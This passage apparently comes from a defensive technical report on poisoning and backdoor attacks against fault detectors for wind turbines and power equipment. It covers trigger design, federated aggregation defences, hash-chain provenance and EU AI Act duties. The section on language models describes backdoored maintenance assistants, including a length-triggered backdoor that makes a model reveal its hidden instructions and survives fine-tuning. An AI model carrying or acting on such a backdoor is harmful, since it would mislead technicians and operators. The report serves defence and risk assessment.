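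This evidence supports taking the attack seriously at a plant that a well-resourced group might target, especially if the group could obtain a good simulation. It is less informative about wear, because the target events lasted minutes or hours, whereas an attacker would have to hide a worn bearing for months while its signals kept changing. However, an attacker who altered data from a vibration sensor that feeds only the detector would not face the main difficulty in the 2022 study. Ozbek and colleagues also point out that studies of continual retraining do not fully describe contamination of a fixed training set, so these results do not apply directly to a model trained once.

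### Deciding when the baseline may move

Martinez and colleagues advise against updating fault detectors continuously, because the model then learns from failures and accepts more and more of them. They prefer to update only after a change has been detected. For a gearbox, a sensible time to retrain is after a documented repair or recalibration, once an inspection has found the machine healthy. The new baseline should then use data from after that work. Retraining every month regardless creates a regular risk that the model will learn to treat wear or an attacker's data as normal, often when there is nothing new to learn.

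An operator who retrains on a fixed schedule should first decide on the slowest fault the detector has to catch, then set the length of the training window to match. If the alarm margin is 3°C and the fault raises the temperature by 0.25°C a month, the window has to be at least 24 months long. A three-month window misses everything slower than 1.5°C a month, so this calculation is worth doing before choosing a window for convenience. Real readings are noisy and wear is rarely steady, so the calculated length is a minimum.

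The operator can keep a **frozen reference model**, a copy of the detector trained on a verified healthy period and never retrained, and run it beside the current one. In the wear example, it would raise the alarm in month seven, whatever the retrained model had learned by then. The operator can also revert to it. In one version of their analysis, Kloft and Laskov assume that the detector reloads a safe earlier state and stops updating when false alarms exceed a set rate, which requires a saved copy of that state.

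A frozen model can raise false alarms as conditions change, but much of that change is predictable enough to handle without retraining. Martinez and colleagues recommend training on a full year of data so that every season is covered. *A Scalable Predictive Maintenance Model for Detecting Wind Turbine Component Failures* (2019) describes a system that adjusts temperatures for the season before the model uses them. In tests on 150 turbines, the system predicted gearbox, generator and main-bearing failures up to one or two months ahead.

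A detector can handle wind speed in a similar way. In *Non-stationarity in Correlation Matrices for Wind Turbine SCADA-data*, Bette, Jungblut and Guhr (2022) studied 98 turbines at the Thanet offshore wind farm in the UK for about three weeks. They found that the relationships between signals, such as rotor speed and power, switch between a few patterns, mainly because the turbine's controller changes its behaviour with the wind. They suggest comparing new data with the pattern for the current wind speed. The study left out temperatures, so it is still unclear whether the same patterns would work for oil temperature.

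A repair can permanently change a turbine's normal readings, and someone then has to replace the detector's reference. The person approving the replacement needs to see the work order, the size of the change and whether neighbouring turbines changed too. Letzgus checked for changes in neighbouring turbines by comparing each signal with those from at least five neighbours. If all the turbines warm up together, the weather is a likely cause, but if only one does, someone should inspect its gearbox.

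Approval takes time, and Martinez and colleagues warn that manual checks become unworkable for large fleets. A fleet of 1,000 turbines with ten models each needs 10,000 models. Letzgus's figures suggest at least 2.4 changes per turbine per year, or 2,400 across that fleet.

Automatic drift detectors can shorten the list of signals to check, but they are not very accurate. Martinez and colleagues compared the warnings from ten detectors with changes that four experts had marked in three years of data from 98 turbines. One of the most sensitive detectors found 82% of the marked changes, but only 41% of its warnings matched a marked change. At those rates, it would produce about 4,800 warnings a year for the same fleet, or 19 every working day. One or two people could check that many, though the estimate combines two studies that looked at different signals.

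Drift detectors also don't reliably detect poisoning. *Online AutoML* (2026) compared drift warnings with the location of poisoned samples in data from networks of internet-connected devices. None of the warnings coincided with a poisoned sample when the poisoning flipped labels, but a few did when it added noise, such as one of 24 in one test. The absence of drift warnings is therefore no reason to approve a new baseline.

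Small changes can also add up when a person approves each one. Someone who approves twelve increases of 1°C, each with a plausible explanation, has approved a rise of 12°C. The approval form should therefore show the total change since the last verified healthy period, and a retrained model should still have to pass a test on known faults before it goes into service.

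## Hidden triggers, bought-in models and shared training

Testing a model on known faults would expose most of the poisoning described so far. For example, if someone has relabelled early bearing wear as healthy, the model will miss cases of it in the test. A model with a backdoor can pass the same test, because a backdoor is a learned response that occurs only when a particular pattern, the trigger, appears in the input.

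Instead of relabelling 21 of the 40 records of early bearing wear in the earlier training set, an attacker could leave all 40 alone and add 20 copies with a small dip in the oil temperature and the label "healthy". A flexible model can fit all 60 records by learning that this vibration means wear unless the dip is present. If the operator then tests on 50 genuine cases without the dip, the model trained on relabelled records misses all 50, but the backdoored model may catch all 50.

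The attacker also has to make the trigger, the dip, appear in the live readings as the bearing wears, whereas relabelling needs access only once. Wear lasts for months and the trigger would have to be present at every check, so a backdoor is better suited to hiding a short event than a slowly failing bearing. The exception is a naturally occurring trigger, such as an unusual combination of load and weather, which needs no tampering with the live readings. An operator can look for natural triggers by calculating the miss rate separately for each operating condition.

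### What a trigger looks like in sensor data

A trigger in sensor data is a pattern in one or more signals, such as a brief dip, a faint ripple or a slight shift at a fixed time. Triggers are harder to hide in sensor data than in a photograph. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, while a day of ten-minute averages from one sensor contains 144. Changing 14 numbers alters less than 0.01% of the image but about 10% of the day's record.

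The physical process further limits the pattern. Several hundred litres of gearbox oil cannot cool by 10°C in a second, and if the sensor also feeds the controller, the oil cooler will react to a false reading. Averaging also removes short patterns, since a 6°C dip lasting five seconds changes a ten-minute average by only 0.05°C. Someone who edits the historian avoids these limits, but the altered signal still has to agree with the other signals. In *Mind the Intention*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) found that physical checks could expose two earlier attacks, because the altered data sometimes showed solar panels producing power at night or wind power that did not match the wind speed. Their own attack, designed to respect such limits, produced almost no obvious violations.

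### What the experiments found

Jiang, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Attacks on Time Series*, first tried simple triggers that pushed some readings to the signal's highest or lowest value. These worked 43% to 62% of the time. They then trained a neural network to generate a different small pattern for each record, limited to 10% of the signal's range. With 10% of the training data poisoned, these patterns worked 81.6% of the time on average across 13 public datasets, and accuracy on ordinary data fell by about five points. An attacker who also controlled the training succeeded about 99% of the time, with a loss of just over two points. An operator who has only the poisoned model could miss even a five-point loss, because they don't know what a clean model would have scored.

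Dong, Sun and colleagues showed in *TrojanTime* (2025) that an attacker can add a backdoor to a finished model without its training data. They altered an unrelated dataset until the model assigned examples to every category, then continued training the model on copies of that data with and without the trigger. With a fixed trigger, the attack succeeded 86.3% of the time on average, while accuracy on data without the trigger fell from 81.8% to 73.9%.

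Those averages combine some effective backdoors with some broken models. On one set of heart recordings, the trigger worked every time and the network's ordinary accuracy fell only from 94.2% to 93.9%. On a dataset with four categories, the trigger also worked every time, but another network's ordinary accuracy fell from 100% to 25.9%. That network was probably giving almost everything the same answer, which any routine test would reveal.

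Other researchers have attacked forecasting models, which many normal-behaviour models rely on. If a trigger makes the model predict 71°C for a gearbox that should be at 62°C, an actual reading of 71°C produces no residual and no alarm. *TimeGuard* (2026) identifies BackTime, published in 2024, as the first backdoor in a forecasting model. *Beyond Immediate Activation* (2026) describes a backdoor whose effect can be delayed, so a tester cannot rely on finding it right after the trigger.

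Xiang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *BadTime*, extended such attacks from forecasts of 12 time steps to forecasts of 720. Five of their seven public datasets came from the electricity sector, and four of these recorded the loads and oil temperature of transformers in China. The researchers poisoned 10% of the training samples by default, though 1% also worked. The trigger brought the forecasts about 60% closer to the attacker's chosen pattern, and the average error on ordinary data rose by only 0.7%. Two anomaly detectors flagged readings with the trigger about as often as clean ones. The experiments did not measure whether a fault went undetected.

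The attack by Chen and colleagues also used energy data, to mislead the software that plans how local electricity grids run. In simulations of one planning task, the trigger raised operating costs from 1.3% to 18.5% above the lowest possible.

In *Backdoor Attacks on Fault Detection and Localization in Cyber-Physical Systems*, Jean and Kuniyilh (2026) simulated voltage faults on a standard test grid and added a trigger to healthy training records without changing the correct labels. The trained model then classified faults with the trigger as normal. The attack worked with 10% of the data poisoned and became more reliable as that share increased, although the attacker in this study could also take part in the training.

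| Study | Data | Share poisoned | Effect of the trigger | Ordinary performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | 13 public datasets, two of them on household electricity use | 10% | 81.6% success | Accuracy about 5 points lower |
| Dong and colleagues | Eight public datasets, none on energy | None; they altered the finished model | 86.3% success | Accuracy down from 81.8% to 73.9% |
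| Xiang and colleagues | Seven public datasets, five from the electricity sector | 10% (1% also worked) | Forecasts about 60% closer to the attacker's pattern | Error 0.7% higher |
| Jean and Kuniyilh | Simulated voltage faults | 10% or more | Lower F1 for every type of fault, shown only in charts | Accuracy down from 87% to 84% |

None of these four studies used readings from worn bearings or gears. They make it likely that someone could put a backdoor in a gearbox detector, but a risk assessment for such a detector should not use their attack success rates.

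### What comes with a supplier's model

An operator who buys a trained detector from a turbine maker or software company also gets the supplier's decisions about which records show healthy machines, when wear began and how high to set the alarm threshold. Mistakes in those decisions are probably more common than backdoors. For example, a model trained on turbines in a cold climate may flag a normal summer temperature as a fault, or the supplier may have set the threshold so high that the detector misses real faults.

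The same applies when a software company builds its product on a large pre-trained forecasting model. The product then also depends on another organisation's training data. Recent robustness tests of such models have altered the models' input readings, which is evasion, so they provide little evidence about poisoned pre-training.

An operator without the training data can still run some checks on a bought-in model. A checksum or signature shows whether the file is the one the supplier released, but not what the model has learned. Running the model on the operator's own verified faults measures its miss rate on local equipment, and would reveal a fault type that the model misses because it was mislabelled in the supplier's data. This test would not reveal a backdoor unless the test records happened to contain the trigger.

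Searching for the trigger directly is difficult. Suppose a detector reads 20 signals at 144 times, and a tester tries ten sizes of change at each point. That makes 28,800 single changes to one record from a worn gearbox. At a thousand tests per second, a computer can try them all in half a minute, but trying every pair of changes takes about 415 million tests, or nearly five days. Xiang and colleagues used triggers that altered 28 values, which gives far too many combinations to search this way. A search can still find crude backdoors, such as a single false value that always makes a worn gearbox look healthy.

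Neural Cleanse, a tool developed for image models, shortens the search by calculating the smallest change that would make the model assign inputs to each category. A category that needs an unusually small change is suspicious. In tests by Jiang and colleagues, the tool and its repair step reduced the success rate of simple triggers by 42 to 62 percentage points, but that of the generated triggers by only 1 to 6.

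An operator can also try to remove a backdoor without finding it. Xiang and colleagues tested three ways to do this on a delivered model. Pruning deletes the parts of the network that are least active on clean data, which might contain the backdoor. It removed only 12% to 34% of the backdoor's effect, even after they deleted 90% of the channels in one layer. Fine-tuning, which means continuing the training on clean data, removed 18% to 52% with 5% of the original amount of data, and 86% to 95% with half of it. Fine-pruning, which is pruning followed by fine-tuning, removed 21% to 68% with 5% of the data and 62% to 98% with half of it. An operator with that much trustworthy data might do better to train a new model. Ordinary forecasts stayed accurate after every treatment, so an operator could not tell from their accuracy whether the backdoor was gone.

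The most practical safeguard is probably a second, simpler detector that the operator trains on its own verified records. The supplier's trigger is unlikely to work on a model trained on different data, and a person can investigate when the two detectors' results differ. This also helps catch honest mistakes, but not faults that the simpler detector can't detect. For anything else, the operator depends on the supplier's attestation of how it made the model.

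### When sites share a model instead of data

Federated learning lets several sites train one detector without pooling their records. In each round, a central server sends every site the current model, each site trains it on local data, and the server combines the resulting changes to the model's internal numbers. Operators can learn from each other's faults while keeping their maintenance records confidential, but nobody outside a site can inspect the records behind its update.

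The usual way to combine updates is to average them. Suppose ten wind farms share a model, and one of its numbers is the oil temperature at which the alarm sounds. Nine farms propose values from 65.6 to 66.4°C, which average 66°C. If the tenth also proposes 66°C, the shared value is 66°C, but if it sends 126°C, the shared value rises to 72°C. A worn gearbox at any of the ten farms that runs at about 72°C would then set off the alarm only about half the time.

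The median barely moves, as in the earlier alarm example. With ten values in order, it is the midpoint between the fifth and sixth, here 66.05°C. A trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest values before averaging. Without 65.6°C and 126°C, the values add up to 528.4, and dividing by eight also gives a mean of 66.05°C.

Both rules have a drawback when an honest site is the unusual one. Suppose another of the model's numbers controls how strongly a rare vibration pattern raises the wear score. Only one farm has seen the fault that causes this pattern, so its update would raise the number by 2, while the updates from the other nine would leave it unchanged.

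| What the ten farms send | Average | Median | Trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm temperature, all honest | 66.0°C | 66.0°C | 66.0°C |
| Alarm temperature, one false value of 126°C | 72.0°C | 66.05°C | 66.05°C |
| Change for a rare fault, seen by one farm | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Change for a rare fault, seen by two farms | 0.4 | 0 | 0.25 |

With averaging, the shared model applies a tenth of the farm's change in the first round. If that farm keeps sending the remaining difference and the others keep sending zero, the total change reaches 1.3 after ten rounds. With the median or trimmed mean it stays at zero, so the other nine farms never get a model that recognises a fault the tenth has already had. The result in the last row also helps an attacker, because two sites that send the same false value can get some of it past this trimmed mean.

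#### A poisoned site in an engine fleet

Mitra, Nipu and colleagues (2026) ran the test closest to equipment wear in *Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics*. They divided 200 of NASA's simulated aircraft engines, which run until they fail, equally among four sites. The model predicted each engine's remaining life and whether it would fail within 30 flights. One site added a trigger, a sudden low temperature at the compressor outlet, to 30% of its records and labelled those records healthy.

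With ordinary averaging, the trigger worked 94.9% of the time. The F1 score for detecting imminent failure fell from 0.891 on ordinary data to 0.093 when the trigger was present. The poisoned model's typical error in estimating remaining life was 16.9 flights, compared with 16.6 for an unpoisoned model, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

The poisoned site trained normally on its altered data, so its update looked much like the others. The median and trimmed mean, which guard against extreme values, therefore stopped only about half of the attacks. The two rules gave identical results with four sites because the trimmed mean dropped the highest and lowest values and averaged the middle two, which is also how the median of four values is calculated.

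A rule called Krum did much better. It adds up the distances from each site's whole update to the updates closest to it, then uses only the update with the smallest total.

| Success of the trigger | Four sites | Six sites | Four sites, more varied flight conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 94.9% | 45.8% | 99.9% |
| Trimmed mean | 49.8% | 18.2% | 92.6% |
| Median | 49.8% | 11.6% | 92.6% |
| Krum | 6.4% | 3.4% | 16.1% |

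More honest sites diluted the attack, but every defence worked less well when conditions varied more. Real wind farms differ in weather, age and turbine type, so the last column may be the better guide to them. Krum learned from only one site in each round, which raised the typical error from 16.6 flights to 18.7 even with no attack.

The experiment did not test the rare-fault problem, because each kind of engine data was present at two of the four sites. Krum would probably handle it badly, since the only site with a particular fault is likely to send an unusual update. Mitra and colleagues also warn that Krum would probably fail against an attacker who alters only the few network layers that matter most to the backdoor. They chose the trigger size because it worked in the simulation, and did not check it against real engine data.

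When each site kept its own final layers and shared only the earlier part of the model, ordinary accuracy improved but the attack was not reliably stopped. The backdoor was in the shared part, and honest sites were affected about as badly as the attacker's own site. Combining this design with Krum reduced the trigger's success rate to 2.8%.

Operators who train a model together should therefore not rely on the combining rule to handle rare faults. A site that has seen one can share the inspection report and a sample of readings, and the others can add the verified case to their own training data. The operators should also limit each site's weight in the shared model. Servers often weight updates by the number of records behind them, so a site could gain influence by exaggerating its record count.

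### Language models in maintenance

Maintenance assistants built on language models answer technicians' questions and summarise work orders. Some also label maintenance records, as the model in the study by Malyi and colleagues did for wind turbines. A poisoned assistant could mislabel the data used to train a wear classifier, even if nobody had attacked the classifier directly.

In October 2025, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that 250 poisoned documents were enough to put a backdoor in language models of every size they tested, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but the same 250 documents were enough, even though they made up only about 0.00016% of its training text. Many researchers had assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage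 of the data, which would make large models much harder to poison. The nearest-neighbour detector described earlier has a similar weakness, since five records can defeat it however large the baseline is.

In the main experiments, the model learned only to produce gibberish when a short trigger phrase appeared in a prompt. A technician would notice gibberish immediately, whereas a believable instruction to leave a worn bearing in service would be far more dangerous but may be harder to teach. The researchers also found that the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the training data when they fine-tuned existing models, but they did not establish whether this pattern holds for much larger models or more complicated behaviour.

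Later work shows that a backdoor can survive further training. In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), the trigger is the length of the input, so a search for strange words would not find it. The researchers trained a model to reveal its hidden instructions when the trigger was present, then fine-tuned it on an unrelated task, sorting news articles. The backdoor still worked about 40% of the time. The model sorted 91.55% of the articles correctly, almost the same as the 91.68% for a model that started without the backdoor. Fine-tuning a general model on a company's own maintenance manuals may therefore not remove a backdoor it already has.

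Many assistants look up manuals and past work orders when they answer. A false page among these documents can change the advice even if nobody has poisoned the model, and correcting the page fixes the problem. If the assistant also writes labels, the operator should record which ones it wrote, and a person should check any change from "worn" to "healthy" against the original inspection report before the new label enters the training set.

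## Proving where training data came from

Checking a label against the original inspection report helps only if nobody has altered the report. Provenance is a verifiable record of where data came from and who changed it. An operator can use this record to detect many alterations without judging whether the readings look plausible. The record depends on hashes and digital signatures, which software companies have long used to show that a download is genuine.

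### Hashes and signatures

A hash is a short code like the checksums mentioned earlier, but a good hash also resists deliberate tampering. A toy version shows the idea. Begin with a starting number, here 483. Multiply it by 7, add the first reading and keep the last three digits, then repeat for each further reading. For oil temperatures of 62, 62 and 63°C:

483 × 7 + 62 = 3,443, keep 443

443 × 7 + 62 = 3,163, keep 163

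163 × 7 + 63 = 1,204, keep 204

The hash is 204. If someone changes the middle reading to 71°C, the hash becomes 267. This toy hash is easy to cheat, because raising the middle reading by 1 and lowering the last by 7 leaves it at 204. SHA-256, a widely used real hash, has about 10⁷⁷ possible values, and no publicly known method can find two sets of data with the same hash.

An intruder who can edit both the data and its stored hash can defeat a hash check, since anyone can calculate a new hash. A digital signature protects against this because making one requires a secret number called the private key, while checking it requires only a public key. In a toy version of RSA, an older signature method, the public key is 1,081 and the private key is 169. To sign the hash 204, the signer raises it to the power of 169, divides by 1,081 and keeps the remainder, which is 747. To check the signature,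 anyone can calculate 747 × 747 × 747 = 416,832,723, divide by 1,081 and get the remainder 204. If the hash of the data is now 267, it doesn't match the signed hash.

Forging a signature for 267 is easy in this example because 1,081 is 23 × 47, and anyone who finds those factors can compute the private key. Modern RSA keys have more than 600 digits, and nobody can factor them in practice. A large enough quantum computer could, so newer signature methods don't rely on factoring being hard.

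A hash chain links batches of data by starting each batch's hash from the previous batch's hash. The 483 above was the previous day's hash.

### One edited reading in three batches

Suppose a small computer beside the turbine's controller, called a gateway, hashes and signs one batch of readings a day.

| Day | Readings | Starting number | Signed hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March | 61, 62, 60°C | 0 | 483 |
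| 2 March | 62, 62, 63°C | 483 | 204 |
| 3 March | 60, 61, 62°C | 204 | 401 |

On 4 March, someone changes the second reading for 2 March in the historian from 62°C to 71°C, so that the model will learn to treat hot oil as normal. That night, a program recalculates each day's hash from the historian's data. The hashes for 1 and 3 March match the signed ones, but 2 March gives 267 instead of 204. The signature on 204 is still valid, so the gateway signed that hash and the data has changed since.

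An investigator now knows which day's data changed and that the other two days are intact. If the same check passed the night before, the edit happened within the past 24 hours, which narrows the search in the historian's edit log. The failed hash doesn't show which reading changed, who changed it or whether they meant to. The investigator can use a backup to find the changed reading, because any copy that hashes to 204 is the original, and comparing it with the historian reveals the 71.

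An intruder with more access could try to cover the edit.

| What the intruder changes | What the operator can detect |
|---|---|
| The reading | The 2 March hash is 267, not 204 |
| The reading and the stored hash for 2 March | The signature belongs to 204, and the 3 March hash becomes 010, not 401 |
| The reading, plus the hashes and signatures for both days, using a stolen private key | Every check in the plant passes, but a copy of the last hash kept elsewhere is 401, not 010 |

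The operator should therefore send the latest hash every day to someone the plant's administrators don't control, such as an outside auditor. That one hash is enough because it depends on every earlier reading in the chain.

### The procedure in order

Much of the following procedure comes from *AI Data Security*, guidance that the US National Security Agency published in May 2025 with CISA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agencies of the UK, Australia and New Zealand. The details about turbines and labels are adaptations of that guidance.

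1. Identify each source. Give every sensor, gateway, supplier and person who contributes data a unique identity, and record each sensor's position, units and last calibration.
2. Sign readings as close to the sensor as the equipment allows. A signature added in the historian can't reveal a change made in the SCADA server. Keep the private key in a chip that can sign data but won't release the key.
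3. Hash each batch and give it a sequence number, so that a missing batch leaves a gap. Hourly batches locate an edit more precisely than daily ones.
4. Log every change in an append-only record, where people can add entries but not alter old ones. A correction becomes a new entry, signed by the person who made it, and the original value stays.
5. Have the person who inspected the machine sign the label.
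6. Tie each model version to an exact snapshot of its training data.

A single company can keep the append-only record in a database table linked by a hash chain, rather than a blockchain, if someone outside the company holds the latest hash.

Signing labels takes more thought than signing readings, because one label can depend on claims from different people. In the earlier work-order example, the technician can vouch only for the worn bearing found on 1 April. An engineer judged when the wear began, and that date determines the labels on weeks of records, so the engineer should sign it separately. Each person also needs their own key, because if a whole crew shares one login on a tablet, the signature doesn't show who signed.

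For the snapshot, the training program writes and signs a manifest, which lists the hashes of every data file, the labels, the cleaning script, the settings and the finished model. If someone discovers years later that a label was false, a search of the manifests will find every model trained on it. The manifest should also name the records that the analyst left out, and why. Leaving out the signed records of a bearing failure would keep the model from learning from that failure, and every signature on the remaining data would still be valid.

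The NSA recommends verifying the database when a training run begins. If the check fails, the operator should abort the training and audit the database for changes. Aborting a fault detector's training causes little disruption, because the current model can keep running while somebody investigates.

### What a valid signature cannot show

A valid signature shows that data hasn't changed since someone with the key signed it, but not that the sensor measured the right temperature or that the inspector was right. The abnormal stretch in Rezazadeh's 2016 gearbox data would have passed every check described here, because the readings were genuine and the mistake was treating them as healthy. The NSA likewise says that signed metadata gives context about a piece of content but can't establish whether it is "true".

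A second sensor can expose readings that were falsified before they were signed. If two thermometers in the same oil normally agree to within 2°C, an attacker who controls one of them can't add 9°C without leaving an obvious gap. The two should use separate wiring and, ideally, separate controllers, since changing how a shared controller converts resistance to temperature could shift both readings. A technician can also take a reading with a handheld thermometer at each inspection.

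Labels need supporting evidence that the inspector didn't produce alone. Besides the parts invoices mentioned earlier, an oil laboratory can send its particle counts directly to the engineering department, and the signed label can include hashes of photographs of the bearing.

A second person, preferably with a different manager, should have to check this evidence and approve any later change to a signed label. Changes from "worn" to "healthy" deserve the most attention. The workload is probably manageable. In the study by Malyi and colleagues, the language model changed the maintenance type on about 4,000 work orders from nine years of records, which is fewer than two per working day for the whole fleet. Only some of those changes would turn a worn label into a healthy one.

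Even when a second person has to approve each label, the two people can collude or make the same mistake, and approval can become a formality. But if a label turns out to be false, the record identifies both the person who assigned it and the person who approved it.

### Fitting this to an old plant

Many controllers are too old to sign their readings. A gateway can sign on their behalf, but many of these controllers use protocols such as Modbus, which in its basic form cannot verify who sent a message. Someone who can tamper with the cable between the controller and the gateway can therefore alter a reading before the gateway signs it. Putting both devices in the same locked cabinet leaves less of the cable exposed. The gateway also needs protection, since the attackers in Poland got into similar devices.

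Data historians cause another kind of false alarm. To save space, many of them store a reading only when it departs from a straight line by more than a set tolerance, and fill in the missing values on request. Suppose the gateway signs readings of 62.0, 62.2, 62.1 and 62.3°C, and the tolerance is 0.2 degrees. The historian may keep only the first and last, then return 62.0, 62.1, 62.2 and 62.3°C. These readings no longer match the signed hash, although nobody has tampered with them.

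The operator can solve this by storing the signed batches separately, before the historian compresses them. Ten-minute averages of 20 signals take up only about 8 megabytes per turbine per year, though raw vibration data needs far more. If the operator must train on the historian's version, the export program should sign it as a new dataset and record the compression tolerance and how gaps were filled. The file format must also stay fixed, because "62" and "62.0" have different hashes.

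Signed timestamps can also be wrong, since they show only the time on the device's clock. If that clock is an hour off, records from before a repair can be labelled healthy. In much of Europe, 02:10 local time also occurs twice on the night the clocks go back in October. Operators should use Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), which has no daylight saving time, and record both the controller's time and the gateway's. The hash chain preserves the order of the batches even if both clocks are wrong.

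#### Grading the unsigned archive

Most operators who start signing data today will have an archive of unsigned records going back years, including nearly all their examples of known faults. Signing the archive now is worthwhile because it exposes later edits, but it can't reveal earlier ones. Discarding the archive would leave too few fault examples to learn from, so it is better to grade each part by how much independent evidence supports it. The grades below are a suggestion, not an industry standard.

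| Grade | Evidence | Suitable use |
|---|---|---|
| A | Signed at the gateway, and every check passes | Training, setting thresholds and testing, if independent evidence supports the labels |
| B | Unsigned, but matches a copy that the same people could not edit, such as an old offline backup | The same as A, after a second person has reviewed the labels |
| C | Unsigned and without a second copy, but consistent with invoices, oil tests and other records | Training, provided no fault type depends on it alone |
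| D | Conflicts with other evidence, or has an unknown history | Investigation only |

Each signal and label should be graded separately. For example, a grid operator's electricity meter can confirm a turbine's old power readings, but not its oil temperatures. For a normal-behaviour model, records claimed to show healthy operation most need supporting evidence. An operator with records of ten old bearing failures can review each one by hand, and should do so before putting any of them in grade D.

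### Which parts of the May 2025 guidance suit a plant

The guidance's signed ledger, hashes and check before training apply well to plant data. Its advice to ask outside suppliers for a formal certificate that their data and models contain no known compromised data also applies. The certificate has limited value because it covers only known compromises, so a supplier who has never looked for any can truthfully sign it.

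The NSA recommends quantum-resistant signatures. They are useful here because a turbine can run for 20 years or more, and someone who breaks an older signature method during that time could forge records with old dates. The newer signatures are larger: ML-DSA, a common type, takes at least 2,420 bytes, compared with 64 for a popular current method. At one signature a day, that is less than a megabyte per turbine per year. An operator whose gateways can't yet produce quantum-resistant signatures can rely on the outside copies of the hash chain to expose backdated records.

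Other recommendations solve different problems. Encryption keeps readings secret, but an administrator who can decrypt them can also edit them. The guidance lists anonymising data as a defence against attacks on machine learning, but removing the inspector's name from a label would destroy the evidence of who made it. Several pages cover datasets collected from the web, which an attacker can poison by buying expired web addresses, in some cases for as little as $60. This matters to companies that train language models, and indirectly to buyers of maintenance assistants built on them, but not to an operator training a gearbox detector on its own readings.

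Advice to outnumber poisoned records by adding slightly altered copies of existing ones could mislead an operator, because the copies keep any false labels. In the earlier bearing example, 21 of 40 records had false healthy labels. Replacing each record with five variants gives 105 false labels and 95 correct ones, so most labels are still false. Adding newly verified cases of the same fault would help.

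The NSA's least suitable advice for turbines is that slow, gradual changes are more likely to be drift, while abrupt and dramatic ones are more likely to be an attack. This is dangerous because wear and a patient attacker both change the data slowly, as the section on retraining showed. The guidance also advises retraining regularly on the latest data, which would worsen the effect of mistaking an attack for drift. Whether a change has a documented cause is a better test than how quickly it happened.

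### What the law requires

The guidance is voluntary. In the European Union, Articles 10 and 15 of the AI Act come closest to a legal duty to protect training data, and they apply to high-risk AI systems, as the Act defines them. Article 10 requires suitable management of training, validation and test data, including its origin, labelling and cleaning, and requires the data to be as free of errors as possible. Article 15 requires, where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning. Neither article prescribes hashes or signatures, but showing where data came from would be hard without records like those above.

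These duties fall on the provider, which is the organisation that develops a system (or has it developed) and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. An operator that builds its own detector is usually the provider. An operator that only uses a high-risk detector has lighter duties, such as keeping the logs it generates automatically for at least six months. That minimum is too short for investigating wear that takes years to develop.

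The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026. It moved Article 10's rules on sensitive personal data elsewhere but left these duties in place. It also confirms that a high-risk system counts as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements if it meets certain conditions of the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products.

#### Is a wear detector a safety component?

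A detector used in supplying electricity, gas, heating or water is high-risk if it is a "safety component". The amended definition covers components that are intended to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property, or whose failure endangers people or property. It excludes systems used only for aspects of performance or efficiency unrelated to safety.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) give wear detection as an example of a safety function when neglecting the maintenance could directly endanger the infrastructure and cause physical harm or damage. The draft excludes a predictive maintenance tool for gas pipelines because the existing safety systems keep working independently of it.

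The electricity examples are just as hard to tell apart. According to *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a summary by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, the draft treats a system as high-risk if it detects anomalies in grid data to monitor critical functions such as shutdown procedures. But the European Commission says that a system that warns a grid control centre of impending outages is not high-risk, because it is only one precaution among several.

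The examples make most sense if the classification depends on what else would prevent an accident, and the draft tells readers to consider backup systems. A gearbox detector is probably not a safety component if the turbine also has regular inspections and independent automatic shutdowns. The answer is less clear for a detector that has replaced inspections of a large transformer near a public road. Operators who inspect less to save money may therefore bring their detectors closer to the high-risk category.

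The draft adds a condition that would exclude many operators. It covers a system only if a member state has formally identified the organisation using it as a critical entity, meaning a provider of essential services under a separate EU directive. But the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026), the companion volume on general principles, says that the guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The draft also focuses on systems meant to protect, while the amended law separately includes systems whose failure would endanger health and safety. Operators shouldn't rely on the draft alone if a missed fault could injure someone.

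A detector can also be high-risk as a safety component of a regulated product, and wind turbines generally count as machinery. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026) explains that the 2026 amendments moved machinery to a part of the Act where most of the high-risk provisions no longer apply directly. The Commission must instead add AI requirements to the EU's Machinery Regulation. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* says these requirements will apply from 2 August 2028.

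The high-risk rules apply to critical infrastructure from 2 December 2027. Detectors already in use by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, though those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Whether routine retraining could count as a significant design change is a question to ask a lawyer before the deadline.

Technical standards are late as well. A provider that follows the EU's "harmonised" standards is legally presumed to comply with the parts of the Act they cover. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that only one such standard for high-risk systems had appeared, on quality management. The others were still in development, so providers don't yet have a harmonised standard to follow for protecting training data.

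#### Power-sector and industrial standards

In North America, the mandatory Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards cover computers whose failure or misuse could affect the power grid within 15 minutes. A detector that warns of wear weeks ahead will usually not meet that criterion, although a data historian on the same protected network may still have to meet some of the requirements.

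IEC 62443, a family of international standards for industrial control systems, is voluntary unless a contract or regulator requires it. One part, IEC 62443-3-3, calls for systems that can detect and record unauthorised changes to stored information. This capability would support the procedure above, but the standard doesn't specifically cover training data or labels.

IEC 62351 adds security to the communication protocols that power companies use, so a receiving computer can check who sent a message and whether anyone altered it on the way. The computer normally discards the proof after checking it, and the historian then stores only the number, without the proof. An operator buying new controllers should ask for signatures that stay with the stored data, because support for IEC 62351 doesn't guarantee them.

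## Screening data and limiting the influence of what gets through

Signed data can still be wrong, so operators also need to screen for suspect records and remove them before training. Because no screen catches everything, it also helps to train the model in a way that limits how much a few bad records can change it. In a fault detector, both methods can mistakenly exclude or discount genuine records of a rare fault, because those are also few and unusual.

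### Checks based on engineering knowledge

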